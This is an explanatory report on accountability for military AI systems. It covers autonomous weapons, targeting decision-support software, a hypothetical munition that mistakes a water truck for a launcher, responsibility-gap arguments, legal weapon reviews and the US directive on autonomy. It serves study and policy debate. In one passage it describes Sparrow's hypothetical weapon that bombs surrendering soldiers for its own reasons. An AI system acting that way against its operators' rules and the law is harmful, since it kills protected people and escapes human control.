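# Ethics committees, red teaming and accountability mechanisms for military AI systems

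## Military AI systems and the people who answer for them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to schedule repairs, sort intercepted radio messages and plan supplies, among other things. Accountability becomes a serious problem when software helps decide what to attack. Some weapons find and strike targets on their own, and some programs recommend targets to an officer who orders the strike. If a civilian dies as a result, the engineers, the officials who approved the system, the commander and the operator have all contributed, and each can blame the others.

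Three kinds of mechanism are most common in proposals for holding people accountable for military AI systems. Ethics committees and other review boards judge a system or a policy, usually before soldiers rely on it. Red teams attack a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Audit trails record, in time order, what a system received, what it produced and what people did, so that others can reconstruct an event.

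States have not agreed on binding rules specific to lethal autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva ended with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Meanwhile, the general law of war applies, and each state otherwise relies largely on its own checks.

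### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Most other definitions also depend on the capacity to select and engage targets, as Sari (2026) notes in a University of Exeter working paper.

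An early example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. For more than thirty years, the Harpy has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars without a person selecting each one. That arguably puts it within the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

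Weapons like the Harpy home in on radar emissions, which can be done with simple software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes such weapons as predictable for that reason. Newer munitions use machine learning, in which software derives rules from examples, and can try to recognise a vehicle by its appearance. Sari expects this to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and environments. But machine learning systems can be brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training examples, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on targets in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

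A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally makes the decision. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, distinguishes three tasks such systems perform, which are describing a situation, predicting how it will develop and prescribing what to do about it.

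Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* walks through a fictional AI-enabled attack. Algorithms scan satellite images for changes that might mean an enemy is massing troops or making weapons. In a month they flag twelve sites of unusual activity as potential targets, including one where unmarked trucks have been coming and going. All this happens well before anyone launches a weapon. An error at this stage passes through more people before a strike than a later error would, so more people have a chance to catch it, and more share responsibility for it if no one does.

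Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for over ten years, and Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) argues that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI. The boundary between autonomous weapons and other systems is also less firm than the definitions suggest. The Pentagon recognises an intermediate type, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

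Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or operator-supervised depends partly on how forces use it. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, so forces reportedly use them as semi-autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. Used this way, an Altius does not strike if its operator does nothing, whereas an operator-supervised weapon attacks unless its supervisor intervenes.

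### The water-truck case

In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition searches an area for air-defence launchers. Its software labels a civilian water truck a launcher, with a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.85. The operator has 15 seconds to abort the attack but does not, and the munition strikes the truck. The munition had received a software update twelve days before the strike, after its testing and official approval.

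Five parties were involved. A developer built the recognition software, officials approved the munition for use, and a tester examined how the munition performed. A commander sent it to search that area, and an operator watched it and held the abort control. Under the definitions above, the munition is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon because it could strike without anyone's consent.

Software of this kind gives each object a score between 0 and 1 and treats anything that reaches a set threshold as a target. A score of 0.91 does not by itself mean a 91 per cent chance that the object is a launcher. Suppose, for illustration, that an area holds 2 launchers and 200 other vehicles, and that the software flags 95 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag about two launchers and two harmless vehicles, so about half of its alarms will be false. A higher threshold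 would produce fewer false alarms but miss more launchers. The person who sets the threshold therefore chooses which mistakes to risk, long before the operator sees a vehicle.

### What accountability consists of

In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens to describe accountability as a relation between an agent, who must explain their conduct, and a forum, which judges it. The forum must be able to demand information, discuss it with the agent and apply a sanction. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that bound the king of England. It named twenty-five barons as the forum, let any four of them bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and backed the demand with force.

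GC REAIM uses the word more loosely, for a moral obligation to explain or justify what one did, which can exist even where no one has the power to enforce it. The stricter sense has the advantage that an outsider can check whether some body has the power to demand answers and act on them. Applied to the water-truck case, the stricter sense gives roughly the following, though the forums and penalties differ by country.

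| Who answers | For what | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The recognition software and its faults | The defence ministry as customer; a civil court | Loss of the contract; damages |
| Approving officials | Clearing the munition for use | Ministers; the legislature | Dismissal; loss of authority |
| Tester | How well the tests matched real conditions | The head of the test organisation; the legislature | Reprimand; removal |
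| Commander | Sending this munition to this area | Superior officers; a military court | Loss of command; prosecution |
| Operator | Not aborting | The commander; a military court | Discipline; prosecution |

Moral responsibility is a judgement about whether the person deserves blame, which none of these entries settles. It depends on what the person knew and could control. It does not require a forum, so a tester may rightly feel responsible for the truck even if nobody ever asks about the tests. When harm occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible for it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

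Criminal guilt is narrower, because a court must find that the accused committed a defined offence with the required state of mind. GC REAIM stresses that the use of AI does not remove this requirement. An operator who honestly mistook the truck for a launcher did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle, so a conviction for deliberately doing so would be hard to obtain. The same operator might still have to explain those 15 seconds to a board of inquiry and lose the post.

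Civil liability is a duty to compensate. Some legal systems impose it on the maker of a defective product without any finding of fault, so a company can be liable even when no individual in it did anything blameworthy. According to GC REAIM, international law does not make companies directly liable, so a claim against the developer depends on national law. A state, by contrast, is responsible under international law for breaches attributable to it, even if an autonomous system made or influenced the decision. An injured country can therefore make a claim against that state, but state responsibility does not identify which of the five people in the table should have acted differently.

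### The chain of command and the law of armed conflict

Most military accountability runs through the chain of command, in which orders go down, reports come up, and each person answers to the one above. Political leaders and senior commanders set the aims, officers below them plan operations, and tactical units carry them out. Commanders and operators consult legal advisers and work under rules of engagement, which state when they may use force. GC REAIM believes this structure stays in place when militaries adopt AI, although decisions are harder to trace through the chain when they involve software whose logic is not transparent.

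Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders also answer for violations by people under their effective authority and control if they knew or should have known of the violations and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine concerns authority over human beings, and GC REAIM warns against stretching it to cover machines. A munition is not a subordinate that can disobey or be punished, so the water-truck commander does not answer for its error as a commander answers for a soldier's crime. Any case against the commander has to rest on what the commander or other people did.

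The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, defines what the people who answer for military AI systems owe to civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three duties that matter here.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, at all times. They may never deliberately attack civilians, and they may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military objective. A water truck serving civilians is a civilian object. Hitting it by mistake is not the same breach as aiming at it knowing that it serves civilians, and investigators would have to establish how the mistake arose.

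Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both are assessed as of the time of the decision. A commander may accept some risk to bystanders to destroy an air-defence launcher, because doing so may bring a large advantage. If a water truck is mislabelled as a launcher, the error affects the proportionality judgement as well as the choice of target, because the people making that judgement count an advantage that destroying the truck would not bring.

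The duty of precaution requires those who conduct operations to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to them. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and an attack must stop if the target turns out not to be. This is the duty most at issue in the water-truck case. Much depends on what was feasible: whether 15 seconds allowed any real check, and whether someone could have allowed more time.

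### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to accept the machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. When a system is usually right, its users come to see checking as wasted effort and are less likely to notice when it is wrong. GC REAIM expects stress, ambiguity and poor training to increase this reliance. It also worries that forces may rely on such systems to keep them within the law, which would further reduce the role of human judgement and leave operators approving outputs without scrutiny.

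Lack of time is a separate problem that calls for a different remedy, because even an operator who completely distrusts the machine may be unable to stop it. Oliverio's September 2026 article, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a Washington hearing where critics raised this danger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon that picks a target from faulty sensor data, with an operator who cannot override it in time.

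Either explanation would fit the water-truck case. The operator may have seen the score of 0.91, assumed the software was right and not looked closely at the image. Better training, or a display that did not show the score first, might have helped. Or the operator may have looked hard and been unable to tell a water tank from a launcher in the time available. The fault would then lie largely with whoever decided that 15 seconds was enough, and disciplining the operator would punish the wrong person.

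### Where the checks fall in a system's life

Many of the important decisions about a military AI system are made long before a strike. GC REAIM follows a framework from the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering body, that divides a system's life into nine stages. The first is deciding what the system is for, followed by development, purchase, testing, training users and briefing political leaders. The system is then introduced into service and used by tactical units. In the final stage, the force reviews the system and reuses or retires it. The stages overlap, and testing in particular recurs.

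Review boards, red teams and legal reviews do most of their work before use, when a force can still change or refuse a design. In a legal review, a state checks whether it can use a new weapon lawfully. Audit trails record what a system does during use, but engineers have to build them in earlier because investigators cannot recover data that the system never stored. Investigations come after the harm. Kun wants their findings to inform the next version of the system, since he sees better future conduct as the purpose of accountability.

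Software complicates this order because it keeps changing after a force has accepted it. The IEEE framework allows updates in service only after additional reviews and assessments. In the water-truck case, the update came after the approval and the tests, so the officials and the tester had judged an earlier version of the software than the one the munition was running when it found the truck.

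## Whether anyone is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does

Each of the five people in the water-truck case has someone to answer to, but that does not show that any of them deserves blame. Some philosophers think that as weapons become more autonomous, nobody will deserve blame for what they do. Their argument comes mainly from two papers. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced that term in discussing lifts, cancer diagnosis and robot pets, and *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) made a similar case about weapons. The combined argument is as follows.

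1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning system, or enough foresight of what it will do.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias supplied most of the reasoning about control and foresight. Sparrow ruled out the programmer, the commander and finally the machine as responsible, then added a moral argument. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because an army owes at least that to the people it kills and to their relatives. He accepts that every war has accidents for which no one is to blame, but concludes that it would be unethical to use a weapon that would typically leave no one to blame.

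### Control and foresight

Matthias argues that the maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave and transfers control to the user through the operating manual. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Sometimes neither is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss.

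He then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross from pictures of ground it has already covered. It falls into a hole again. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. In older software, an engineer could read and correct each rule. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which engineers can probe only by feeding it test inputs and watching the results. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to predict. Their makers have to permit some errors because the systems learn by trial and error, and the system in operation is no longer quite the one they tested.

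This only partly describes the water-truck munition. Its recognition software may well be a network that nobody can interpret, but nothing in the case suggests it learns in flight. It changed when someone sent it an update. A tester could have examined that exact version before the munition flew, so the lack of control was partly due to a human decision about timing.

The claim about foresight is also weaker than it looks, because makers can often predict how frequently a system will fail even when they cannot predict a particular failure. Matthias dismisses this reply in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a doctor who prescribes a drug with a known rate of dangerous side effects still has to weigh that rate, even though the doctor cannot tell which patient the drug will harm. With the illustrative numbers given earlier, about half of the munition's alarms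 would be false. A commander who knew this and sent the munition over a road full of lorries could have foreseen that it would probably hit one, though not which one.

Control can also come earlier than the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes, but people still blame the driver for drinking beforehand. Philosophers call this tracing. Matthias accepts something like it when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but most replies to the responsibility-gap argument depend on tracing.

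### Whether the machine could be responsible

Sparrow asks what punishing a robot for war crimes would involve. Someone could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to fight in place of soldiers would defeat the purpose, since its destruction would matter as much as their deaths. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

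The claim that the machine is not responsible looks safe, since hardly anyone proposes to put present-day munitions on trial, but it may not be compatible with the claim that nobody controls the machine. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that Sparrow's argument requires a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them, and that this idea is incoherent. If the munition does not really decide anything, its behavior follows from what people built and ordered, and no new decision-maker is involved.

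Sparrow's paper contains a possible answer in its comparison with child soldiers. Children make real choices in combat and their commanders do not fully control them, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to end up in a similar position. I think the comparison helps his critics at least as much as it helps him.

The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of conscripting children under fifteen and using them in fighting. His crime was sending them into combat, regardless of what each child did there. A court or legislature could likewise treat fielding an uncontrollable weapon as a crime in itself.

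The weapon in Sparrow's main example is also far more capable than the water-truck munition. It bombs soldiers it knows are surrendering, for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. Sparrow compares existing weapons to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, though he admits he cannot say exactly what such choosing is. A munition that checks a score against a threshold seems closer to the artillery.

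### The commander who accepts the risk

The most direct reply to the argument, suggested by the artillery comparison, is that commanders are responsible for knowingly using an unpredictable weapon. Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this view, but he objects that it would punish officers for choices they did not control. His objection is strong if an officer is charged with killing the people in the truck, but much weaker if the charge is taking an unreasonable risk with their lives.

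Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, even without any other causal link to it. This would give the relatives of the dead somebody to confront and make the volunteer more eager to have the weapon tested. But a minister who signs such an undertaking and then does everything right is not guilty if the weapon kills someone it should not have. The minister is obliged only to answer for the death, and perhaps to resign.

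The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that it might follow is generally not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader standard in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepting recklessness, but not negligence, for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who trusted an officially approved munition would usually be negligent at worst.

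Command responsibility has a lower threshold, but it applies to this commander only if the operator committed a crime. A commander can therefore deserve blame for the water truck and still face little risk of conviction by a war crimes court. Military discipline covers more conduct. US military law, for example, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, but the prosecutor must first show that the officer had the duty.

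### Sharing responsibility along the chain

In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), the political scientist Marcus Schulzke argues that Sparrow is wrong to look for one culprit. Soldiers are autonomous too, and armies manage this by limiting what each may do and dividing responsibility among the ranks. A private fights with weapons, orders and rules that other people chose. Schulzke would place autonomous weapons in the same hierarchy and divide responsibility for their actions among their creators and their civilian and military superiors.

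This is a realistic picture of how a strike comes about. It also raises what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called in 1980 the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson was writing about government, and his argument does not depend on learning machines. Complicated technology makes the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that such technology makes it harder to explain afterwards what went wrong.

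Part of the problem is ignorance, which good information can reduce, but part would remain even if investigators knew everything. Suppose the developer had few pictures of water trucks and disclosed this. The tester used the vehicles available on the range. The officials accepted the error rate because an operator would be watching, the commander relied on their approval, and the operator relied on the score. Each of them might have acted reasonably or made only a small mistake. Schulzke shows how to divide responsibility among them, but their combined blame may be too small for a death.

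Thompson wanted to judge officials by what they themselves contributed and knew. He rejected the easier options of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. His approach is fairer, but it means accepting that the blame assigned to individuals may add up to less than the harm seems to call for.

### The nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure tends to fall on the person closest to the machine, rather than being spread among many people. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish suggests that a human operator who had little control over what happened can likewise absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

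One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information and made serious errors. Elish criticizes public accounts for dwelling on those errors and paying less attention to how automation had left the pilots short of practice and ill-prepared to take over.

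The water-truck operator is in a similar position. The operator held the abort control, so an inquiry could truthfully write that a human failed to stop the attack. But according to Matthias, a person cannot really supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow. The operator had 15 seconds and a small image of a vehicle, so both conditions may hold.

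Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve every attack would help for a time, but he doubts that armies would keep the requirement. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a force that drops the requirement gains an advantage. He also sees the problem in what this report calls decision-support systems. For example, a fighter pilot may fire at an icon that software has labelled hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but has no way to check the software's judgement.

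### Making states pay

Some lawyers would separate redress from individual guilt. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody could be convicted of a crime. She compares this to the industrial revolution, when factories and railways injured many people and courts developed the modern law of torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation. She proposes making states liable for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of war by their weapons. The international lawyer Diego Mauri has also looked to state liability to deal with cases in which no individual is guilty.

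One practical advantage of the proposal is that a claimant would not need to find out what the operator was thinking. States also have the money to pay claims, and since they choose which weapons to buy, they would have a reason to buy better ones if mistakes cost them enough. The proposal resembles a practice Matthias himself notes, in which societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

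States have voluntarily paid for mistaken attacks before. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability, and it disciplined nobody in the crew. A war-torts rule would make such payments obligatory, but it would need a court or commission that could hear claims against powerful states, and those states would have to agree to it. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so a negligent official might suffer no consequences. Compensation can meet the relatives' material needs, but it doesn't satisfy Sparrow's demand that someone explain why the person died.

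### Duties in advance and blame afterwards

In these arguments, "responsible" can refer to a duty or to blame. A ship's captain is responsible for the passengers' safety from the moment the ship sails, which is a duty. If the ship sinks, people ask whether the captain is responsible for the deaths, meaning whether the captain is to blame. An institution can create a duty with a written order, but neither an order nor a punishment can make an operator deserve blame, because that depends on what the operator knew and could have done.

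Assigning duties affects who may deserve blame later. If nobody has the job of retesting a munition after an update, everyone can say, perhaps honestly, that they thought someone else was doing it. But if a regulation gives the job to a named tester, who can ground the munition until the tests are done, a tester who skips them is plainly at fault. Thompson took a similar view in 2014, when he returned to the problem of many hands and argued for making particular people responsible in advance for how an organisation is designed. In the United States, senior review assigns some of these duties to named Pentagon officials, and records of human decisions can help show whether people carried out their duties.

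The person with the duty has to be able to perform it. An order that the operator must verify every target within 15 seconds would only formalize the operator's role as a crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent. Even if the force assigns every duty sensibly and everyone performs theirs, a munition may still hit a water truck, and nobody would deserve blame. Sparrow could accept this as an ordinary accident of war if it were rare. His argument applies with full force only if careful people using the weapon would regularly cause such deaths, which depends on how the weapon performs.

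### The UN principles and the treaty talks

The main international statement on the subject is a set of eleven non-binding guiding principles that the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted in 2019. The CCW is a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Under one principle, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons throughout a weapon's life cycle, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for accountability under international law, which includes operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

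This makes sense as an instruction to states to ensure that people hold the necessary duties, but it does not refute the responsibility-gap argument. One of Sparrow's own premises is that a machine cannot be accountable, and it does not follow that some human must be to blame. The same reasoning appears in the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a later negotiating draft by the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under that draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the wording in March but added that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, which is close to Matthias's first premise.

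The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair presented the report the following week and said that it contained agreed elements for a possible instrument, including human judgement and control, and measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the group's progress but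 was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Instead of opening those negotiations, the November conference left the expert group to draft the possible accord by 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Farge's Reuters article *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the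 lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Farge also reports that some observers and former officers now suggest that states consider a separate process outside the convention's consensus rule.

### Who is to blame for the water truck

With no further mechanism in place, the case against the operator is the weakest, unless the operator never looked at the image. The commander's share of the responsibility depends on how much civilian traffic the commander expected in the area and whether anyone had passed on the false-alarm rate, neither of which is known. A commander who knew that lorries used the road and how often the munition mistook them for launchers took a risk that is hard to defend.

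The responsibility of the developer, the tester and the officials depends largely on whether the update caused the mistake. If the older software would have recognised the truck as harmless, the tester and the officials may have judged it correctly, and investigators would look instead at whoever changed it and whoever let the new version into service untested. If the older software would have made the same mistake, the original tests and approval need a closer look. Investigators could find out by running both versions on the same images, if someone had kept them.

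So somebody may well be to blame, and the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe is not the main obstacle to identifying them. The most likely candidates are the people who chose 15 seconds and the people who allowed the update without new tests. Perhaps nobody made either choice consciously. If no one had the job of deciding whether an updated munition needed retesting, the next person to question is whoever should have assigned that job.

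## Approval before a weapon is fielded

Armed forces decide who must retest a weapon, and when, mainly through their weapons approval procedures. Most states that have such a procedure rely on a legal review. The United States adds a review of certain autonomous weapons by top Pentagon officials, who also judge whether the weapon is dependable and leaves enough room for human judgement.

### Legal review under Article 36

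Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state that buys a weapon abroad must make its own determination even if the seller has already made one. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. The United States is not, but since 1974 the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy.

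Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed to blind. They then ask whether the weapon is bound to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. They judge it by its normal or expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

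The water-truck munition would probably pass legal review for at least some uses, because no treaty bans it and a commander can direct it at launchers where there is little else to hit. A careful reviewer might approve it only for areas with few civilian vehicles. If a commander then sent it over a busy road, the breach of that condition would matter after the strike. But a legal review cannot show that a particular attack was lawful, and the commander and the operator must still meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution in each attack.

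Under Article 36, each state chooses its own reviewers. Sweden set up a committee in 1974 that brings lawyers together with officers, doctors and engineers. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews, and in the United States each service uses its own lawyers.

Researchers have generally counted about twenty or fewer states that systematically review new weapons. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or even to disclose that it has a review procedure. One of the CCW's eleven guiding principles repeats the duty to review new weapons but gives no method for reviewing autonomous ones.

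### How software complicates the review

A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell can rely on fairly stable facts, such as its blast radius and how far it tends to land from the aiming point. With recognition software, the share of alarms that are false depends on where a commander uses it. In the earlier illustration, an area held 2 launchers and 200 other vehicles, and about half the alarms were false. If the area held only 20 other vehicles, about one alarm in ten would be false. The munition could be lawful to use in the emptier area and very hard to justify in the busier one, so a verdict on the weapon is of little use unless it describes the places it covers.

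The lawyer also depends on engineers for the error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the software mislabels fewer than 1 per cent of harmless vehicles, testers would have to show it about 300 such vehicles without a false alarm, because software with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have roughly a 5 per cent chance of passing that test by luck. The 300 vehicles would also have to resemble those in the area where the munition will fly, since testers would learn little about how the software labels water trucks, for example, if the test included none.

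A software update can make all of this evidence out of date. Suppose a new version gives slightly higher scores to everything with a long cylinder on its back, and the share of harmless vehicles above the threshold rises from 1 to 3 per cent. The busier area would then have about six false alarms for every two real ones. The threshold would still be 0.85, and an operator would see nothing different on the screen.

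In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats a weapon modified after an earlier review as subject to a new one. This worked fairly well when a modification meant a new warhead or a longer range. But developers may now change software every few weeks, and a ministry with a handful of weapons lawyers cannot repeat a full review each time. It has to decide which changes need one, and the amount of code changed is a poor guide, because retraining a network on a few hundred new pictures can alter its behaviour in unintended ways.

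Systems that learn during use are even harder to review, for the reason Matthias gave. A reviewer could try to approve limits within which the system may change. It would be simpler to forbid learning in the field, so that the software changes only when someone installs a new version. The water-truck munition already works this way, so its force had a clear moment to stop and review it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A program that ranks suspicious buildings is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it may count as part of a means or method of warfare if officers use it to choose targets. A state that decides Article 36 doesn't cover such programs could review all its missiles without reviewing the software used to choose their targets.

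### Which American weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal policy, which the department can change without asking Congress. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control, so someone could assess an area and launch a weapon that then operates autonomously.

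Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they fall within one of several broad exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary purchasing process instead. So do operator-supervised weapons that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons do not select humans as targets. The 2023 revision added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, for example by jamming it, are also exempt. The directive does not cover cyber operations, mines or unguided munitions, among other things.

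The defensive exemption exists because a gun firing at incoming missiles has few civilian objects to confuse them with, and a crew that waits for permission may die. If the water-truck munition were American, it would need senior review even though an operator watches it, because it searches for launchers on the ground instead of intercepting an attack. A manufacturer could avoid the requirement by having the operator select each target, which would make the munition semi-autonomous, but an operator who approved every alarm without checking it would add little protection.

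### What the officials check

Under the 2023 revision, three officials approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior officer in the US armed forces). Before fielding, the weapon needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The revision kept this two-stage structure from the 2012 text, which set out what the officials must ensure at each stage.

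| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated that they can |
| Timing | The weapon can finish an attack within the time its users intend, or else stop or seek more human input | No separate check |
| Failures | The design makes unintended attacks and loss of control less likely or less harmful | Enough safeguards are in place |
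| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | The tests assess performance under those conditions |
| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training, a display they can understand and clear steps for switching functions off |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

Officials should ask about the 15 seconds in the water-truck case at both stages. At the design stage, they could ask how an operator would tell a tanker from a launcher in that time, while engineers could still easily lengthen it. Before fielding, they could ask for results from trials in which operators had to abort attacks on civilian vehicles. If only four in ten operators managed it, the abort control would not provide much human judgement. But the directive sets no minimum, so officials could still decide that four in ten was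 enough.

The 2023 revision also created a working group on autonomous weapons, made up of staff from the offices concerned. It helps the officials with their reviews and advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs one. The group has no vote, but it has influence because it does detailed work, such as reading test data, that an under secretary is unlikely to do personally.

### Waivers for urgent need

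In cases of urgent military need, the officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every part of the senior review except the legal review. Lawyers will then have found that the weapon can be used lawfully in at least some circumstances, but the three officials may never have reviewed its safeguards, display or test results.

There is a reasonable case for a waiver. If a new kind of drone is killing soldiers every night, a weapon that sometimes fails may be much better than none, and more soldiers would die during a year-long review. But armed forces use weapons most when needs are urgent, which is when the review could be waived. A waiver granted for one campaign could also outlast it, because the 2012 text set no time limit.

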